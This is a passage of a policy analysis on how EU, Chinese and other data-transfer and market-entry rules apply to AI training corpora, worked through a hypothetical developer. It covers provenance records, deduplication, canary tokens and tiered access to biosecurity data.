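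Critics doubt that the EU should extend transfer rules to non-personal data. DIGITALEUROPE, in *Data transfers in the data strategy* (2022), asked lawmakers to delete the rules on such data from the draft Data Act. It also argued that limits on who can own a cloud company rest on a misunderstanding of the problem of foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that shutting American firms out of sensitive cloud work undermines the partnership behind transatlantic security. Both organisations represent companies that sell cloud services across borders, and their arguments barely address a developer that buys a dataset, copies it and trains on it.

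The stronger objection is that if the EU restricted exports of industrial data and others responded in kind, European developers might lose more than American ones, who have larger stocks of data. The Commission's own strategy describes Europe as short of training data and criticises localisation abroad for cutting European companies off from foreign sources.

The EU also bans its member states from requiring companies to keep non-personal data on their territory, except for reasons of public security, and the Omnibus would preserve that ban. Under the Council's May draft, a government that invokes public security must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat and go no further than necessary. It would be sensible to apply the same test to the measures the Commission has promised, although supporters of external controls can reply that a company whose secrets leak in California or Shenzhen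 cannot rely on common rules and the Court of Justice, as it can inside the EU. A ban on exporting milling-machine logs would probably fail the test, while a limit on exporting detailed maps of the electricity grid might pass.

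## Combining the rules in one corpus, and what a purpose-built instrument would need

Suppose Northmere starts a training run in 2027 for a model that reads, writes and speaks. It pre-trains on the crawled pages and the German forum archive. It then fine-tunes on the Beijing recordings and on European conversations that raters in Kenya have scored, and copies the finished weights to data centres in other countries. Each flow has its own rule:

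| Flow | Rule that applies | Permission needed | Party responsible | If the permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Crawled pages | Probably no transfer rule; the rest of the GDPR may apply | None to export; a legal basis, usually legitimate interest | Northmere Inc. | No export permission to lose; a regulator may order erasure |
| (b) Forum archive | GDPR, Chapter V | Northmere Inc.'s Data Privacy Framework certification, or Module One of the standard clauses | The forum company for the sale; Northmere Inc. for its promises | Sales stop; Northmere must keep protecting the archive, or return or delete it |
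| (c) Conversations | GDPR, Chapter V | The parent's certification, or binding corporate rules | Northmere Ireland | Deliveries stop; a regulator may order an end to storage of anything sent unlawfully |
| (d) Beijing recordings | China's export rules | Separate consent, plus a contract, certification or security assessment, depending on numbers | The Beijing company; Northmere Inc. under its contract | Exports stop; nothing recalls earlier recordings automatically |
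| (e) Rating in Kenya | GDPR, Chapter V | Module Two | Northmere Ireland | Northmere Ireland closes the login; the contractor returns or deletes its copies |
| (f) Weights | Chapter V, if the weights contain personal data and the GDPR covers them; the American bulk data rule for some customers | None, or a contract with the cloud provider | Northmere Inc. | The provider deletes its copy; the model runs elsewhere |

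Only in flow (e) does a lapse reliably end the recipient's use of the data.

The training run also has to fit the purpose attached to every dataset in it, so each new supplier can only narrow the permitted uses. If the forum contract allows one text model and the Chinese contract specifies a voice model, training a single model that writes and speaks arguably breaches both. Northmere could train a separate voice version on the recordings, or leave out the datasets with the narrowest terms.

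### Inspections and consent under two laws

Contracts in both systems require a foreign recipient to cooperate with the exporter's regulator. Suppose Northmere Ireland hires a firm in Chengdu to rate replies to European users who write in Chinese. Under the EU clauses, the firm agrees to answer the Irish regulator's enquiries and accept its audits. After a leak, the regulator asks for the conversations on the firm's servers.

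Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law bars the firm from giving personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The article has no exception for information that came from Europe. The Chinese term for law enforcement also covers administrative agencies, so a privacy regulator probably counts. The firm would have to breach its contract, breach Chinese law, or wait for an approval that may not come.

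Northmere Ireland can reduce the problem in advance by keeping the conversations and access logs in Dublin and letting the raters see the conversations only on screen. The Irish regulator could then get its evidence from Northmere Ireland. Viewing the conversations from China would still be a transfer, and Northmere Ireland would have to show that Chinese law does not defeat the contract, which TikTok failed to show. That assessment should cover Article 41, which may stop the firm from keeping its promise to cooperate. Northmere Ireland could also audit the firm, since a private company is not a foreign authority. But the firm might reasonably refuse if Northmere Ireland meant to pass the results to the regulator.

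The same conflict arises in the other direction. China's standard contract makes Northmere Inc. accept inspections by the Cyberspace Administration of China over the Beijing recordings. If Northmere stores the recordings with European conversations, an inspector may see both. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order does not by itself justify disclosure, so Northmere would need an international agreement or another ground for the transfer. It should therefore keep the two collections apart until training starts, and keep separate logs.

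European law lets a developer rely on legitimate interest, a ground that Chinese law lacks. Chinese law does let companies use information that people have published, within a reasonable scope and unless the person refuses, but an exporter that relies on consent must get separate consent for the export. A company that wanted a single legal ground for the whole corpus would have to choose consent, which it cannot get from the people whose information is on crawled pages.

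Age limits differ too. China treats all information about children under 14 as sensitive. When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states may lower the limit to 13. A developer that applied the strictest rule to everyone would exclude 15-year-old speakers whom Chinese law treats like adults.

Developers that export data from China also have to satisfy its AI rules. Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, studied health data and found that a company must meet both the ordinary export rules and AI rules on lawful sourcing, consent, data quality and annotation. She advises foreign companies to assume that many kinds of sensitive health and training data will have to stay in China.

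### Records lost in deduplication

Most of these duties apply to particular records. To honour a speaker's withdrawal of consent, or to pass only the permitted part of a corpus to another company, Northmere must know where each record came from, but its own data cleaning can erase that information.

Developers remove repeated text, partly to reduce memorisation. A common method for finding near-copies is MinHash:

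1. The program splits each document into overlapping sequences of a few words.
2. It runs every sequence through many random functions and keeps the smallest result of each function as the document's signature.
3. It compares two signatures. The share of matching values estimates the overlap between documents A and B, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B stand for their sets of sequences.
4. It groups documents whose overlap exceeds a threshold, often about 0.8, and keeps one from each group.

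The answer about bicycle gears could be in the corpus three times, from the crawl, the purchased archive and a public dataset. If the program keeps the crawled copy, the surviving record shows no contractual limits. When the forum company later ends its contract for breach, Northmere can delete every file marked as coming from the archive and still have the answer.

Northmere might defend this, since the forum's contract covers the copy the forum sold, not one Northmere found elsewhere. But a company could then escape the terms of any dataset by keeping the least restricted copy. It is safer to attach the sources and conditions of every discarded copy to the one that is kept. Northmere also has to carry that record through the next step, when its software turns documents into tokens, joins them into long sequences and shuffles them.

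Keeping a record for each document would take little storage. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, contains 15 billion documents. A 200-byte record for each would take 3 terabytes, about 5% of the space the text occupies. The main expense would be finding the information to record when the supplier never had it.

### What provenance audits have found

The largest audits come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces the sources and licences of AI datasets. In 2023 it examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and had error rates above 50%. In a 2024 audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, it found that fewer than a third carried restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with non-commercial restrictions.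 These restrictions had disappeared as people repackaged the material. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concludes that ambiguous or missing metadata undermine compliance.

Later work in narrower fields has similar findings. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists the data behind music models, and 43 of its 105 table rows record only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. Those entries show that documentation is missing, not that the data is unlawful. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that its auditors had to piece together the size and origin of some datasets in each language from scattered tables. They also found two resources whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although the methods sections contradicted this. They ask anyone who merges datasets to disclose the full chain of sources.

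These audits suggest that few buyers could find out whether their data left a country unlawfully. A company that cannot name a dataset's licence is unlikely to know which transfer tool was used to export the data, or for what purpose. The audits cover only licences and sources, so they do not measure how often unlawful transfers happen.

Researchers are also trying to detect which data a finished model was trained on. *idSCD* (2026) compares internal patterns across 27 training configurations, covering emotions, writers' native languages and medical texts, to identify the datasets behind a model. The method needs access to the weights, which a regulator could demand but a forum company could not. Its developers warn against treating the result as definitive proof in legal settings. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) is aimed at data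 owners who suspect unauthorised fine-tuning. Its tests include cases where developers paraphrase a dataset to hide its origin. The same technique can expose private information in the training data, so an auditor who used it on conversations could cause the harm that the privacy rules are meant to prevent.

### Attempts to link the regimes

Governments have built several bridges between transfer regimes, and none yet joins the EU's rules to China's for personal data.

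The most developed is the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, run by a forum of governments that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. An approved body checks a company's practices against common requirements and certifies it. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report April 2025-2026* (2026) records that the system started in June 2025 with about 100 certified companies, covering more than 2,000 entities, and that participation grew by 30% in nine months. Dubai's international financial centre, Japan, Singapore and Bermuda accept certification as a legal basis for transfers. From April 2027 companies must meet 57 requirements instead of 50, with more on sensitive data, children, risk assessment and breaches.

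If Northmere Inc. joined, a Japanese company could rely on its certificate to send it training data, but a German company could not. The certificate also cannot be used to send European data on from Japan. When the Commission approved transfers to Japan in 2019, it ruled out using the system's Asia-Pacific predecessor to send European data onward, because that system's certificate did not bind the exporter and importer to each other.

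The Southeast Asian countries of ASEAN adopted their own model clauses in 2021. ASEAN and the European Commission published a guide in 2023 that compares them with the EU's clauses, and added examples of good practice in 2024. The guide helps a company write one set of procedures for both contracts, but it does not make either contract valid in the other's territory. ASEAN's clauses are voluntary, and companies can adapt them, whereas a company that rewrites the EU's clauses needs a regulator's approval. If Northmere moved flow (e) from Kenya to the Philippines, it would therefore still have to sign Module Two.

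The Greater Bay Area contract has gone further by changing the procedure itself. Since December 2023, companies in Hong Kong and nine cities in Guangdong have been able to exchange personal information under a shared standard contract, however many people it covers, unless the authorities have designated it as important data. The governments began with banking, credit reporting and healthcare and opened the scheme to every sector in November 2024. The recipient may not pass the information outside the area, so Northmere could not bring recordings from Shenzhen to California through Hong Kong. It could try training in Hong Kong and exporting the weights, but it is unclear under the contract whether that counts as passing on the information, and American controls restrict the supply of advanced chips there.

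Talks between the EU and China have a smaller scope. Their communication mechanism, which grew out of political agreements in 2023, aims to help European companies move non-personal data out of China and comply with Chinese law, according to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency. Geopolitechs reported that the first meeting, in August 2024, brought no concrete results. At the second, in Brussels in July 2025, the two sides agreed to set up a working group on car data, according to MLex's *China, EU form working group to boost cross-border automotive data flows* (2025). That may help a European carmaker that wants to train on its Chinese sensor logs, but the talks don't cover the recordings in flow (d), which are personal information.

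National Board of Trade Sweden's *Economic Security and Digital Trade* (2026) concludes that meaningful convergence is unlikely and that an adequacy decision for China is unrealistic. It recommends managing the differences, for example through encryption for European companies operating in China. China is adjusting its rules unilaterally. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reports that a June 2026 plan lets free-trade zones and pilot cities write negative lists for individual data fields. Under the plan, the government will also set national standards for identifying important data in industries from cars to seeds. Clearer lists would help exporters sort a corpus, but only by Chinese criteria.

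### Rules at market entry

Lawmakers can also impose duties on anyone who sells a model in their territory, instead of restricting data transfers. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. These duties began in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

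The Act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever the training took place, so that a developer gains no advantage by training under laxer rules abroad. But preambles guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves, and copyright is normally territorial. Northmere could therefore argue that copying pages in America breaches no European right, so its copyright policy need not cover that copying. The Commission can reply that it is regulating the sale in Europe, not the copying. No court has decided the question.

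Northmere would fill in the Commission's template roughly as follows:

- For the crawl, it names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of text it took.
- For the forum archive, it gives at least a general description of data from third parties.
- For the conversations, it states that it trained on its users' data and names the services they came from.
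- For synthetic data, it identifies the models that produced them.

The sports club's website is probably too small to appear. The template also does not require disclosure of which country the people in the data live in or which tool was used to transfer the data.

China also ties its rules to market entry. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that China requires training data to come from lawful sources. A company that offers a generative service to the Chinese public has to comply wherever it found the data. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand for forbidden content before training, and 96% must pass. A regulator could use the same method to check sources.

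Market-entry rules cover the web crawl, which has no exporter for the transfer rules to bind. They also give the regulator leverage, because the developer wants access to customers. Their weakness is timing. Northmere publishes its summary when it releases the model, after training is over, and the woman who wrote about gears could learn at most that a forum archive was in the corpus. A laboratory that uses its model only internally, or sells it only in other markets, may never have to publish anything.

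### Governing frontier data directly

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) treats data as a means of controlling what models can do, whereas most earlier law protected the people and authors behind the data. It reviews 15 mechanisms and develops five: hidden markers that reveal unauthorised use, filtering of dangerous content, mandatory dataset reports, better dataset security, and identity checks on data vendors' customers.

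The hidden markers, called canary tokens, would suit flow (b). The forum company could add a few invented posts, each containing a random string that appears nowhere else. If a Northmere model completed one of these strings, the company would have good evidence that Northmere had trained on the archive. That would partly make up for the missing audit right in Module One. Northmere could defeat the markers by filtering out odd posts, or by comparing the archive with a crawl and keeping only the text that appears in both.

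Supporters of this approach point out that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites evidence that fairly small models can match larger ones when developers train them on sufficiently specific data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) also argues against rules that cover only the largest models, and adds that many existing laws on sensitive data could apply. On this view, the law should regulate datasets according to what they would enable, which is closer to China's rules on important data than to the GDPR's protection of people.

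Biology has the most detailed proposal. More than 100 researchers called for limits on a narrow band of biological data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the plan to the handling of sensitive health records. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
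| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Data that teach a model general patterns in viruses of animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed, with logs |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use |
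| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known strains, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before any access |

The evidence for starting with data comes from models trained without some of it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did badly on tasks about human viruses. When some members of Bloomfield's team fine-tuned it on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Filtering the original training data therefore worked only until someone else obtained the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels would need revision if models could infer the dangerous properties from ordinary genetic sequences.

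At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their code to the data in a trusted research environment, and staff would check what leaves. The environment should bar the export of raw weights trained on high-hazard data, a restriction that is not explicit in either the EU's transfer tools or China's standard contract. Hospitals and universities already run such environments for health records, though not for large training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding for the computers.

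They would put an independent board in charge of the rules, because funding agencies are too close to the grantees they supervise. The rules would also bind private laboratories, and researchers would get deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. These demands come from experience with America's National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. The proposal covers only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

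### The parts of an instrument

A legal instrument for training data could borrow from all of these. It should apply when a developer adds data to a training corpus, rather than when the data are transferred. The same rule would then cover a post whether the developer crawled it, bought it or collected it from users. Small projects that fall below a threshold of computing power would be exempt unless they train on listed hazardous data.

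A purpose-built instrument would need different roles from exporter and importer. A supplier would be responsible for what it states about a dataset's origin and permissions. The developer would be responsible for the whole corpus and would take on the supplier's duties for anything it crawled, since nobody else can. Labelling firms would remain processors. Northmere Inc. could then no longer leave all liability for a leak by a rater in Nairobi to its Irish subsidiary.

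Each document would need a provenance record. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, shows what one could look like. It gives every file a digital fingerprint, logs each processing step with its inputs, outputs and the person or system that carried it out, and links datasets to the models trained on them. For a corpus, the record should also contain the collection date, the legal ground, the permitted uses and the sources of any discarded duplicates. Because a list of who wrote what is itself personal data, the developer should record the source page rather than the author's identity. The public would see a summary, and the supervisor would see the full record.

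Provenance records establish which datasets were eligible, but a developer could also prove which batches it actually used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing the data, that a fine-tuning run used only approved data and followed a stated policy. Such proofs would suit the Beijing recordings, where the exporter has to take Northmere's word about the purpose.

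The law should supply a short, fixed list of permitted uses, such as pre-training one named model, fine-tuning it, training its successors, testing, and resale. A purpose as general as "training AI models" would no longer be valid. A supplier that agreed to let its data train successor models would do so knowingly and could charge for it.

Weights need separate rules for personal and hazardous data because the dangers differ. For personal data, the developer would run extraction tests before release and either remove any personal data the tests recover or restrict access to the model. It would also keep the weights saved before each fine-tuning stage, so that it could discard a version trained unlawfully. A copy of a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up only 2 terabytes. For hazardous data, the weights should take the level of the most dangerous dataset and stay in the environment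 where the developer trained them.

When permission to use a dataset expires, the dataset should be barred from new training, but finished models should not be affected. Suppose a corpus has 200 licensed datasets, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its permission in a given year. The chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If every lapse forced a retraining, Northmere would have to retrain almost every year. It would be practicable to require developers to leave lapsed data out of the next training run, and to reserve deletion of a model for serious breaches.

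The supervisor would need powers over the developer, wherever the data came from, and staff who can check a corpus. Sampling makes this manageable. If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who traces 300 random records has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer could still hide a whole dataset by leaving it out of the record. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that training at scale is detectable through the computing power it uses. That wouldn't identify the data, but an inspector could check the record against the computing power used. For a standard language model, pre-training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight used. A run of 10^26 operations on 15 trillion tokens therefore fits a model that uses about 1.1 trillion weights per token. If Northmere declared half as many, it would have to account for the remaining operations, perhaps by repeated passes over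 the data.

### Cost, open data, copying and absent states

The National Board of Trade Sweden has found that the GDPR already reduces European trade and productivity by making data flows harder, so adding another instrument needs a good reason. Large developers could probably manage the requirements for new data, because they crawl systematically and can log what they do from now on. Existing corpora are harder to document, so a law could accept "source page and date known, permission unknown" for them and let regulators decide how long developers may keep using that data. Smaller developers would struggle more and might depend on sellers of well-documented datasets.

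Open datasets could remain available under these rules if the duties fell on the developer that trains on the file and the host had only to publish what it knows, since a host that lets anyone download a file cannot vet its users. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, shows that volunteers and academics can assemble a documented corpus. For one part of it, they used the Data Provenance Initiative's records to keep only datasets with open licences and public-domain sources. Models with 7 billion weights trained on the collection performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, both from 2023. However, openly licensed text can still contain personal data, because the person who licenses a page is often not the person described on it.

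The case for openness is stronger for hazardous biology. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that tiered access might have delayed work early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but this would prevent such delays only if the board acted within days. Scientists published the first genome of the virus in January 2020, when few people outside China had heard of it.

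The hardest objection to meet is that data can be copied. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves stress that using data does not use it up, and that anyone can replicate it or, increasingly, generate a substitute. Once the forum archive is on a file-sharing site, no supervisor can recall it. Generated data make concealment easier still. Northmere could have an older model rewrite the archive and then train on the result, which would no longer match any document in the original. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that this may undermine controls on both data and computing. The provenance record could require developers to name the model that generated a text and any source documents it rewrote. That would bind honest developers and give a regulator grounds to punish dishonest ones if an employee reported them, but it would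 not reveal undisclosed rewriting.

Some states will not join, and how much that matters depends on the harm. If only Europe adopted the instrument, it would still cover every developer that sells there, and people whose data those developers handled properly would be better off, whatever happened in other countries. Pandemic risk cannot be reduced country by country in this way, because one laboratory with the dangerous dataset may be enough to cause a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if all nations with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules, but they expect agreement because no country gains from the spread of dangerous biological capabilities. The EU and China needed two meetings to set up a working group on car data, so a treaty on pathogen data would probably have to start with fewer countries and only the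 most dangerous levels of data.
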